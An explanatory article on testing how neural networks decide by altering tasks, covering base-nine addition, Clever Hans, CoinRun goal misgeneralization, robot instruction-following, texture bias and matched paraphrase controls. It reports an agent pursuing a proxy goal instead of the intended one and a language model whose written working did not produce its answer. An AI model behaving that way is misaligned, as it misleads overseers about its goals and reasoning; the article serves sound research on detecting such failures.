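# What a neural network's behaviour on changed tasks reveals about how it decides

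## Why right answers do not show how a network decides

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many additions, multiplications and other simple steps. The input numbers might represent the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the words in a question. People usually read the output numbers as a prediction, such as "this is a cat" or "the next word is probably *Paris*". The details of the calculation depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly, example after example, to improve the predictions. A language model is a network trained this way on text. It answers a question by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word.

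The people who build a network can inspect every weight in it and still not know why it gives a particular answer. One way to find out is to take a task the network does well, change it, and observe how the outputs change. Psychologists have long used this method to study animals and infants, which cannot explain themselves either.

Here, a task is a rule that fixes the right output for each input, together with the instructions or training that convey the rule. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) writes the rule as a function $f_w : X \to Y$, where $X$ is the set of inputs, $Y$ is the set of outputs, and $w$ is the conditions under which the rule applies. People easily forget $w$. For addition, it includes the number base, but few people who write "27 + 62" add "in base ten".

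Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the network's output is right. Testers normally measure it on new inputs but keep the same $w$ as in training. A high score shows that the network agrees with $f_w$ on inputs of that kind. Many different procedures would also agree with $f_w$ on those inputs, and they would all get the same score.

### One sum, several procedures

Suppose a model is given 27 + 62 and answers 89. It might be using a general procedure that works in any base: add the digits column by column from the right, and whenever a total reaches the base, subtract the base and carry one to the next column. Or it might be using a method tied to base ten, such as recalling memorized sums or adding by column with the number ten built in. Both explanations predict the same answers to ordinary base-ten sums, so even a million correct answers to such sums would not show which explanation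 is right.

Wu and colleagues separate the general procedure from the base-ten habit by asking for the same sum, 27 + 62, in base nine. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and its second column from the right is for nines. So 27 means 2 × 9 + 7, which is 25 in ordinary notation, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2, which is 56. They add up to 81, which is written as 100 in base nine because the third column is for eighty-ones. The general procedure reaches this answer by adding each column and carrying. In the first column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which leaves 0 and carries 1. In the second, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes nine again, which leaves another 0 and carries 1 into the third column. The habit gives 89, which is not a base-nine number because base nine has no digit 9.

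A model might also add 27 and 62 as base-ten numbers, get 89, and only then convert the total to base nine. Since 89 is 81 + 8, the model would wrongly answer 108.

| Procedure | 27 + 62, base ten | 27 + 61, base nine | 27 + 62, base nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add in the stated base | 89 | 88 | 100 |
| Always add in base ten | 89 | 88 | 89 |
| Add in base ten, then convert the total | 89 | 107 | 108 |

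Changing the base does not always reveal whether a model is still adding in base ten. In base nine, 27 + 61 is 88, the same as in base ten, because no column reaches nine. A model that adds in base ten therefore still gets it right. Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer in the new base differs from the answer in base ten. The models they tested in 2023 did much worse in unfamiliar bases, but this is not a fixed limit of language models. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem in every base tested.

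Many language models now write out their working before they answer, but that working is itself output and may not show the steps that produced the answer. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) asked a small model for 66 + 50 in base seven, which is 146. The model's working had the sevens column correct: 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one seven with four left over, so write the four and carry the one. But the model then answered 116, the base-ten sum, so its answer plainly did not come from that working. In a second response, which opened with the word "Okay", the model solved the problem both by converting to base ten and by adding in columns, and got 146 each time.

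### How training leaves the question open

Training pushes a network toward right answers on its training examples, whatever procedure produces them. If nearly all the sums in the training text are in base ten, ignoring the base a question specifies adds almost no errors during training.

A better-known fault is *shortcut learning*, where a network relies on something in the input that helps only during training. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines this exactly by splitting the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about $y$, the quantity to predict, that the core part lacks. Once the network is in use, $y$ is independent of the spurious part given the core part. A predictor that relies on the spurious part therefore scores well until the conditions change. The base-ten habit is a slightly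 different fault, because there the network neglects something relevant. Ordinary test scores reveal neither fault because the test repeats the conditions of training.

A network can reach right answers through wrong intermediate ones. In *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), a network identifies playing cards and a logic program computes a result from their values. In one version of the task, a card's value is its rank times a number for its suit, so the 3 of clubs (3 × 2) and the 2 of spades (2 × 3) are both worth six. Networks trained on this version mixed up cards of equal value, or merged them into one, and still got the final result right. Over five training runs, the accuracy of the final results converged to the same level, but the accuracy of the card names settled at widely different levels. The networks did not confuse cards this way in another version,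 where every card had a different value and misnaming one would make the result wrong.

Clever Hans, a horse famous in Berlin in the early twentieth century for answering sums by tapping his hoof, is the classic case of finding the real cue by changing the test. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he and the horse's owner each whispered a number to Hans, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the total. With large blinders on, he was right 89% of the time when he could still see the questioner, but only twice in 35 trials when he could not. Hans was watching for a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. When Pfungst asked for 3 + 4 and kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

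### Three claims of rising strength

"The model uses the base" could mean several things, and they need very different evidence.

The weakest claim is a *sensitivity claim*, which is that the output depends on a certain factor. For the adding model, that factor is the base stated in the question. A single sum can establish the claim if changing only the base reliably changes the model's answer. Refuting it requires many sums whose right answer changes with the base, and the model's answer must stay the same on all of them. An answer of 88 to 27 + 61 in both bases is not evidence either way, because 88 is correct in both. Even after many suitable sums, someone can object that an untested base would have changed the model's answer.

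We also learn rather little from a sensitivity claim. A model that answers 100 in base nine is sensitive to the base, and so is one that answers 108. The factor doesn't have to be relevant to the task, either. Nguyen and colleagues found that the accuracy of small reasoning models on mathematics tests changed by up to 20% depending on the word or phrase that opened their working. The two responses to 66 + 50 could not have shown this, since such models choose their words partly at random. The study's result is good evidence that the opening affects accuracy, but it doesn't show how.

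A *decision rule* goes further. It predicts the network's outputs from its inputs over a stated range, without claiming anything about how the network computes them. Each row of the table above is a decision rule for two-digit sums. One consistent exception within the range refutes such a rule. If the model keeps answering 100 to 27 + 62 in base nine, "always add in base ten" is false. If it keeps answering 89, "add in the stated base" is false. If it keeps answering 90, all three rows are false and a fourth rule is needed. Real models are rarely this consistent, so a careful researcher states how often the rule should hold, and a success rate well below that figure counts against it.

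The range of cases a decision rule covers matters as much as the rule itself. The three rows give identical predictions for base ten, so the model's base-ten outputs cannot favour any one of them. Pfungst's account of Hans amounts to the rule that he starts tapping when the questioner leans forward and stops when the questioner's head jerks up. This rule has a wider range than "he gives the right answer" because it covers the 14 as well as the correct answers.

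The strongest claim is about *mechanism*, the internal steps by which the network turns an input into an output. One such claim is that the adding model sums each column and carries to the next. Outputs can refute this claim but cannot establish it. A model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 in base nine is not carrying at nine. But a model that correctly answers 100 could be adding by column, or it could be converting both numbers to base ten, adding 25 and 56, and converting 81 back to base nine. Carried out without errors, the two methods give the same answer to every sum in every base, so no number of right answers can show which one the model uses.

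A network's answers can look like the results of ordinary addition even though its method may not be one a person would think of. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as positions on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that represents numbers as positions on several circles and adds on all of them in parallel. On a circle of ten, 6 + 8 lands on 4, because 14 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by ten. Other circles do the same with other divisors, and the positions together identify the answer as 14.

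Neuroscientists sort claims in a similar way, using levels that come from David Marr. In a 2024 paper, He, Achterberg and colleagues explain these levels with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it uses a notation, such as decimal numerals, and a sequence of steps, such as adding the smallest digits first and carrying. At the implementation level, it has gears or silicon. They suggest that every study should state explicitly which level its main claim is about. A decision rule belongs roughly to the computational level, while a claim about mechanism involves the other two.

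To test a claim about how a network decides directly, researchers have to look at its internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. A *probe* is a simple predictor that they train to read some quantity from that activity. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to one part of the input or internal activity, made to see what depends on it. Changing "base ten" to "base nine" in the question is an intervention on the input.

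Reading a network's activity and changing it give different kinds of evidence. Goodfire treats a display of the model's activity on the circles as correlational evidence only, and looks for causal evidence by steering the activity along the circles. The same distinction applies to the supposed carry. If a probe could read from the network's activity whether the right-hand column has produced a carry, that would show that the information is present, but the network might not use it. An intervention could then set that activity to its "no carry" value while the network works on 27 + 62 in base nine. If the network adds by columns and holds its carry there, the left-hand column should come to 2 + 6 = 8, and the answer should change from 100 to 80.

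## Choosing a change on which the rival explanations disagree

A changed task can help decide between two explanations only if they predict different outputs for it. In base nine, 27 + 62 meets this requirement but 27 + 61 does not, which a researcher can check by hand before running the network. The researcher therefore starts by listing the rival explanations, then works out what each one predicts under a proposed change, and discards the change if the predictions agree.

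Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, recommended much the same routine for every science. A researcher devises several hypotheses, runs an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, and repeats the process with those that remain. He thought most scientists knew this routine but few followed it from day to day. He also repeated the geologist T. C. Chamberlin's warning that a researcher with only one hypothesis grows fond of it and begins to force the facts to fit it.

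Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version of the requirement for agents in games. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The designer wants the mouse to go to the cheese, but a mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well in training. A *policy* is a mapping from an agent's situation to its action. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze layout $\theta$ when the goal is $R$. If $R$ is reaching the cheese and $\tilde R$ is reaching the corner, a layout cannot distinguish the two goals when

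$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

When the cheese is in the corner, every best policy for reaching the corner is also a best policy for reaching the cheese, so that layout is useless as a test.

A layout that breaks this condition can still be a poor test. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner, one of them passes over the cheese, and the game continues after the mouse takes it. A mouse heading for the corner might take either route, so a mouse that takes the cheese could have either goal. A better layout puts the cheese well away from every short route to the corner.

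### What each kind of change can separate

There are usually several ways to change a task, and they differ in what they leave alone.

| Change | What stays fixed | What it can separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the input | The network, the rules and the goal | Outputs that depend on the edited factor from outputs that do not | The edit may disturb other things too |
| Set two cues against each other | The network, with both cues present | Reliance on one cue from reliance on the other, when they disagree | The inputs can be strange, and the losing cue may still matter elsewhere |
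| Alter the rules | The network and the form of the input | A general procedure from a habit tied to the usual rules | The network may lack some other skill that the new rules require |
| Set a new goal | The network and the scene | Choosing actions to suit the goal from repeating a routine | The goal must be achievable, and the network must accept goals as input |
| Train on a new task | The design of the network and the training method | Different tendencies in what the network learns | A new training run, which produces a different network |

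Researchers can run thousands of input edits quickly, though they also need *baseline edits*, harmless rewordings used to measure how much the output changes anyway. Training is much slower. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained each game-playing agent for about 30 hours on a graphics processor. Retraining also changes the question, because it produces a different network from the one whose behaviour needed explaining.

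Putting two cues in conflict gives striking results, but it is easy to read too much into them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes containing a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. The agent favoured colour over shape, but it might still use shape when colour doesn't settle the matter, for example when choosing between a yellow line and a yellow gem. The experiment could not have detected that.

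### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known agent from the same study plays CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that does well on such levels might be heading for the coin, heading for the wall, or just going right.

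| Explanation | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin moved off the agent's route | Coin moved, and the end wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Reaches the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | Reaches the end | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Passes the coin, stays at the wall |
| Go right | Reaches the end | Passes the coin, stops at the wall | Passes the coin, goes through the wall |

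When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. It still dodged obstacles competently, so the change had not simply made it play badly. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but behaves as if it had a different goal.

The number of coins an agent collects is a poor guide here, because an agent running right will often bump into a coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the result doesn't show that the agent wanted the coin and often failed to get it. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out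 how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than that, so the coin may have had some slight effect on it. However, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports signs that the internal state of its own CoinRun agents does not represent the coin at all.

Moving the coin cannot show whether the agent learned to go to the wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues therefore changed the game so that the agent could pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time. The training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. So the critic had apparently learned to value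 the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to go right.

### A new instruction in a familiar scene

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm, so a tester can change the instruction and leave the scene exactly as it was. Three such models, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, complete between 94% and 97% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. In most LIBERO scenes, though, the layout is enough to identify the task, so a model that repeats whatever it learned to do in that scene would get the same score as one that follows the instruction.

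In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a test called LIBERO-CF to separate these two explanations. Each of its 50 tasks pairs a LIBERO scene with an instruction that the robot could carry out there but had rarely or never met in that scene during its final training. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each task.

A model could score low on the new tasks because it ignores instructions or because the tasks are too hard for it. Fang and colleagues therefore counted separately how often each model completed the new task and how often it completed the old one. On average, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. If difficulty were the only problem, the models would fumble the new task rather than complete the old one in most trials.

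They also recorded which objects the gripper touched. π0.5 touched an object from the new instruction in 30.8% of trials and one from the old task in 65.6%. It must have touched both in some trials, because its two rates add up to 110% on the group of longer tasks.

When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from the scene, π0.5's success on one group of new instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so it evidently had the skill for many of the tasks it had been failing. When they left the scene alone and gave no instruction, its success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 96.9% to 51.7%. A model that ignored instructions altogether would have done equally well without one, so that explanation is also too strong.

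Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, propose a third explanation, that the instruction selects a memorized movement and vision only guides the arm while it carries that movement out. They ran 381 trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes. In 52% the robot repeated the original task, and in 15% it performed some other task from its training. Neither of the earlier explanations easily accounts for the 15%. A robot that ignores its instructions should not switch tasks when only the wording changes, and a robot that follows them should not switch to a task that nobody requested.

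The new explanation also predicts that the robot should go wrong if the instruction stays the same but the objects trade places. The arm followed the target when Chen and colleagues moved it by 10 cm, but when they swapped it with another object, the arm often went to whatever now stood in the target's old place. In all nine trials where they did both, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position.

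Single words may have a similar effect. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a failure in which the word "red" directly triggers a downward movement learned in training, whatever the scene contains. Wulff (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 react strongly to changes in directional words but much less when the instruction names an object that isn't there. This suggests that the models don't look for the named object before they move.

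### When shape and texture disagree

In ordinary photographs an object's shape and texture go together, so a network could recognize the object by either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these images to people and to convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with small filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When their answer matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network, chose it 22.1% of the time.

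Geirhos and colleagues also tried removing texture by using black silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did badly, but perhaps only because such images look so unlike photographs. The composites look more natural, so the study relies mainly on them.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, returned to removing one feature at a time, with gentler methods. ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away fine surface detail but kept the edges. They also cut images into a grid of squares and shuffled the squares, which leaves the texture inside each square intact. The network retained 83% with a 3 × 3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline, but only 28% with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts. They concluded that the network relies mainly on *local shape*, meaning the contours of an object's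 parts.

Some of the disagreement arises because the two designs measure different things. A composite image tests which of two conflicting cues the network follows, while removing a cue tests how much the network's performance depends on it. A network may follow one cue when the two conflict, yet still classify images correctly using the other when the first is removed.

The composites also had faults. Burgert and colleagues point out that the method for copying texture also copied colour and bits of contour, so an answer of "elephant" need not have come from texture. The copied texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image. The human participants answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

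Removing features is imprecise too. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, and shuffling creates artificial edges between the squares. Burgert and colleagues also chose most of their photographs because a ResNet-50 recognized them with high confidence. Such photographs may contain enough cues for a network to recognize them even after one cue is removed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the scoring. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same shape score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. They made new images with shapes and textures that people could easily recognize. On a scale where 1 is complete preference for texture, ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new images and 0.77 on the old ones. The 2018 result is therefore a fair description of what these networks do with its composite images,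 but weak evidence about what they rely on in ordinary photographs.

### How much a result should count

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

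Here $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the explanations and $E$ is the result.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a CoinRun agent that seeks the coin would get it in 95% of test levels, and one that ignores the coin would get it by accident in 55%. Each coin the agent gets favours "seeks the coin" by 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7 to 1. Each coin it misses favours "ignores the coin" by 0.45 / 0.05, or 9 to 1, so it takes about four coins to cancel out one miss. If the tester keeps the coin well off the agent's route, accidental pickups become rarer, and each coin the agent gets is much stronger evidence that it seeks the coin.

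The same arithmetic shows what goes wrong when an explanation is missing from the list. The probabilities below are also invented.

| What the network relies on | Says "elephant" to a cat with elephant skin | Correctly names a photograph after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Overall outline | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Local shape | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose a researcher has thought only of texture and overall outline, and considers them equally likely. The network says "elephant". The ratio is 8 to 1, so the probability of texture rises from 50% to 89%. Ten such answers would make the odds more than a billion to one, if the images were independent of each other. (Images that reuse the same few textures are not.)

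If local shape is added to the list and all three explanations start equally likely, one "elephant" answer gives texture and local shape a probability of 47% each and outline 6%. The ratio of 8 to 1 between texture and outline was correct, but it was a mistake to conclude from it that the network uses texture. More composites would push outline towards zero and the other two towards 50% each, but no number of them would separate texture from local shape. Separating them requires a change on which they disagree, such as smoothing. If the network then names a smoothed photograph correctly, local shape rises to 73% and texture falls to 18%.

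Adding "something else" to the list of explanations doesn't solve the problem. We can give it a starting probability, but it makes no definite prediction, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio between it and another explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that evidence that confirms one theory may confirm others equally well, a general difficulty philosophers call *contrastive underdetermination*.

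Questioning the assumptions behind the predictions can reveal missing explanations. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions. The texture experiment relied on the assumption that the composites carried over only texture, and local shape became a serious rival explanation once Burgert and colleagues questioned that. The CoinRun experiments have a similar gap because the agent always starts on the left. An agent that runs away from its starting point would pass the moved coin and go through the wall, exactly as one that goes right does. Starting the agent at the right-hand end of a level would distinguish between the two.

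## Separating the effect of a change from the effect of any rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that when a language model changes its diagnosis after a tester changes the patient from a man to a woman, the change of wording alone may be responsible, rather than the patient's gender. They gave a DeepSeek model with 8 billion weights 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters to the answer. Swapping "he" for "she", "male" for "female" and so on flipped the model's answer on 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence in each original question flipped 14.1%.

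In counts, that is about 137 questions against 130. To judge whether a gap of seven means anything, we need its *standard error*, which is roughly how much the gap would vary from one random sample of questions to another. If the two percentages came from separate sets of 919 questions, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.149 \times 0.851}{919} + \frac{0.141 \times 0.859}{919}} \approx 0.016,$$

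or about 15 questions. The gap is only half that size, so random variation could easily have produced it, or a similar gap in the other direction.

Both percentages come from the same questions, so the proper test is *paired*, meaning it compares the two edits question by question. Some questions probably flip under almost any edit, and these add to both totals but give no information about the effect of gender. Suppose 70 questions (an invented number) flipped under both edits. Then 67 flipped only when the gender changed, 60 flipped only when the wording changed, and the standard error of the gap is about $\sqrt{67 + 60}$, or 11 questions. A gap of seven could still easily be due to chance.

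Yang and colleagues ran a paired test. They drew 919 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats and keeping each question's two results together, and recalculated the gap. In 27.2% of 10,000 such draws, the gender swap flipped no more answers than the paraphrase did. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if this share, the *p-value*, is below 5%.

Pairing changed the test result for a larger model with 70 billion weights. The gender swap flipped 7.4% of its answers (about 68 questions), and the paraphrase flipped 6.0% (about 55). The formula for separate samples would give a p-value of about 0.12, but the paired test gave 0.038. Gender may therefore have had a small effect of its own on this model, though the evidence is weak. Yang and colleagues ran four tests in this experiment, and 0.038 would not be significant after a strict correction for that.

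### Why an edit brings other changes with it

In CoinRun, a researcher can move the coin and leave every other object where it was. In a prompt, a researcher cannot change only a patient's gender, because the researcher has to express it in words. They can change "28F" to "28M", replace every "she" with "he", or add a sentence stating that the patient is male. Each edit also changes the grammar, the length or the mix of common and rare words, and the model may react to any of these. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a *compound treatment*, because it changes the wording along with the intended factor.

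Epidemiologists call the assumption that fails here *treatment variation irrelevance*. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* explains it as the requirement that an exposure have the same effect on a person however that person came to be exposed.

The same kind of edit can change a text a little or a lot. MedPerturb, a collection of edited medical cases, includes a Reddit post from someone whose arms ache after sneezing. The post is 58 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads), and making it more "colorful" took 222 insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens. A later study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the same kind of edit on the same post by adding only the word "really". A model's answer could easily change after the long rewrite but not after the one-word addition, so "the effect of colorful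 language" has no single value.

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out what researchers can still conclude when a treatment has several versions. Yang and colleagues take three options from this literature: narrow the edit until the choice of version no longer matters, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or settle for an average over versions. They choose a form of averaging and ask whether gender edits change the output more, on average, than harmless edits of the same size.

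But harmless edits cannot control for everything. Stating one fact can change what a reader assumes about other facts. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that people who read that a country is "a democracy" also change their beliefs about where it is. If they then oppose attacking it, the reason could be its government or its supposed location. Language models have a similar problem. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), models simulated shoppers choosing among 40 products at different prices. Changing the price also changed circumstances that the prompt had left unspecified, and the resulting demand curves were implausible compared with those from an experiment with real people.

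A paraphrase doesn't change the stated price, so it doesn't trigger these extra assumptions and can't be used to measure them. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking directly about the background beliefs to see whether they changed. Testers can also state the background details in every version, but this fixes only those details and others closely correlated with them.

### Building a fair comparison

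Yang and colleagues first make a baseline edit for each prompt. The size of this edit matters because heavier paraphrasing flips more answers. When they increased the share of tokens paraphrased in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of flipped answers rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a paraphrase that rewrote half the page would therefore make the swap look harmless, while comparing a long rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would exaggerate the effect of the rewrite.

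They therefore measured the fraction of tokens that each targeted edit changed, and asked GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changed the same fraction to within half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. For the sneezing post, the gender swap changed one token, and the matched paraphrase changed "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". A tester who deletes a possible motive from an agent's instructions needs a similar control, because the deletion also shortens the instructions.

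The next step is to find out how much the answers vary when nothing changes. Because of the randomness in a model's choice of words, the same prompt can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation between questions. If $A(x,\epsilon)$ is the score on question $x$ with random choices $\epsilon$, then

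$$\operatorname{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\operatorname{E}_\epsilon[A]\big] + \operatorname{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big].$$

The first term on the right comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from differences between runs of the same question. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the effect of the second term but not that of the first, which a tester can reduce only by using more questions.

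Pairing helps too, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement "free" because it requires no extra data. If two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where an unpaired comparison of two models can detect only differences of about 11 percentage points or more. Pairing and averaging together lower this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

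Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends checking the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same unchanged model. The measured difference should be zero, within noise.

The last step is to compare the two edits. Let $p_i$ be the original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the targeted edit, $p_i''$ the version with the baseline edit, and $d$ a measure of how far the output moved. For each prompt, the tester calculates

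$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

and tests whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero.

### Measuring how far an output moved

The simplest measure is the *flip rate*, the share of prompts on which the model's answer changes. It misses changes in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, even though the probability of "no" triples from 0.05 to 0.15.

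*Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares the probabilities themselves. If the model gives answer $k$ probability $P(k)$ before the edit and $Q(k)$ after it, the divergence is

$$\operatorname{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}.$$

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. It also depends on which set comes first. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* removes that dependence by comparing both sets with their average, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

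$$\operatorname{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac12\operatorname{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac12\operatorname{KL}(Q \parallel M).$$

With logarithms to base 2, it always lies between 0 and 1.

Neither divergence shows whether "yes" became more or less likely. Yang and colleagues use the *log-odds* for that, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise and fall with the probability $p$. The table compares the measures on three shifts in the probability of "yes".

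| Probability of "yes" | Answer flips | KL divergence | JS divergence | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | 0.073 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | No | 0.101 | 0.021 | +1.21 |
| 0.55 to 0.45 | Yes | 0.029 | 0.007 | −0.40 |

The flip rate counts only the third shift, which is the smallest of the three by every other measure.

When the tester expects an effect in a particular direction, a regression can estimate it. Let $d_i$ be +1 if the edit changes a man to a woman and −1 if it changes a woman to a man, and let $s_i$ be the log-odds after the gender edit minus the log-odds after the baseline edit. The model is

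$$s_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is everything the gender edit doesn't explain. The estimate of the *signed regression coefficient* $\beta$ is the average of $d_i s_i$, so shifts that go up as often as down cancel out.

This can detect an effect that the divergences miss. Suppose a model starts at even odds on every prompt. Changing men to women lowers the log-odds by 1 each time, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 on half the prompts and lowers them by 1 on the rest. Both edits move the output equally far, so the average $\Delta_i$ is zero, but only the gender edit moves it in a consistent direction.

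### One effect that faded and one that survived

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tested whether editing a patient's gender or writing style changes the medical advice that doctors and language models give. To swap the gender, the researchers asked a language model to edit the text, "making no other changes". They reported that gender and style edits influenced the models more than the doctors.

Yang and colleagues repeated the part of this study that tested models, using 100 cases and two Llama 3.1 models. Each model answered three yes-or-no questions per case: whether the patient should manage at home, come in to be seen, or have a test or referral. The four kinds of edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, made the patient sound uncertain, or made the language more colorful. For each model and question, they compared each kind of edit with matched paraphrases on five measures of change,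 making 120 tests. Because so many tests would produce some low p-values by chance, they lowered the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.4%.

Only five tests passed, all of them on colorful language with the smaller model. None of the 60 gender tests passed. On the question about managing at home, colorful language flipped the smaller model's answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

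Yang and colleagues also drew ten answers per prompt and compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeat sampling could explain, but only two of those also passed a test against the paraphrases. Some of the drop from 14 to two may occur because the test against the paraphrases is statistically more demanding.

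To check that the method doesn't also remove real effects, they applied it where they expected to find one. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, from a collection called Bias-in-Bios and asked two Qwen3 models to name each person's profession. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 relative to the paraphrase, which would reduce a probability of 95% to about 92%. The p-value was far below 10⁻¹⁸.

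Hardly any answers flipped. On the larger Qwen3 model, the gender edit changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, because most answers were too far from flipping for a shift of 0.5 to change them. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect measured by flip rate was no longer significant for the smaller model (p = 0.093), but the effect measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence still was (p = 0.00002).

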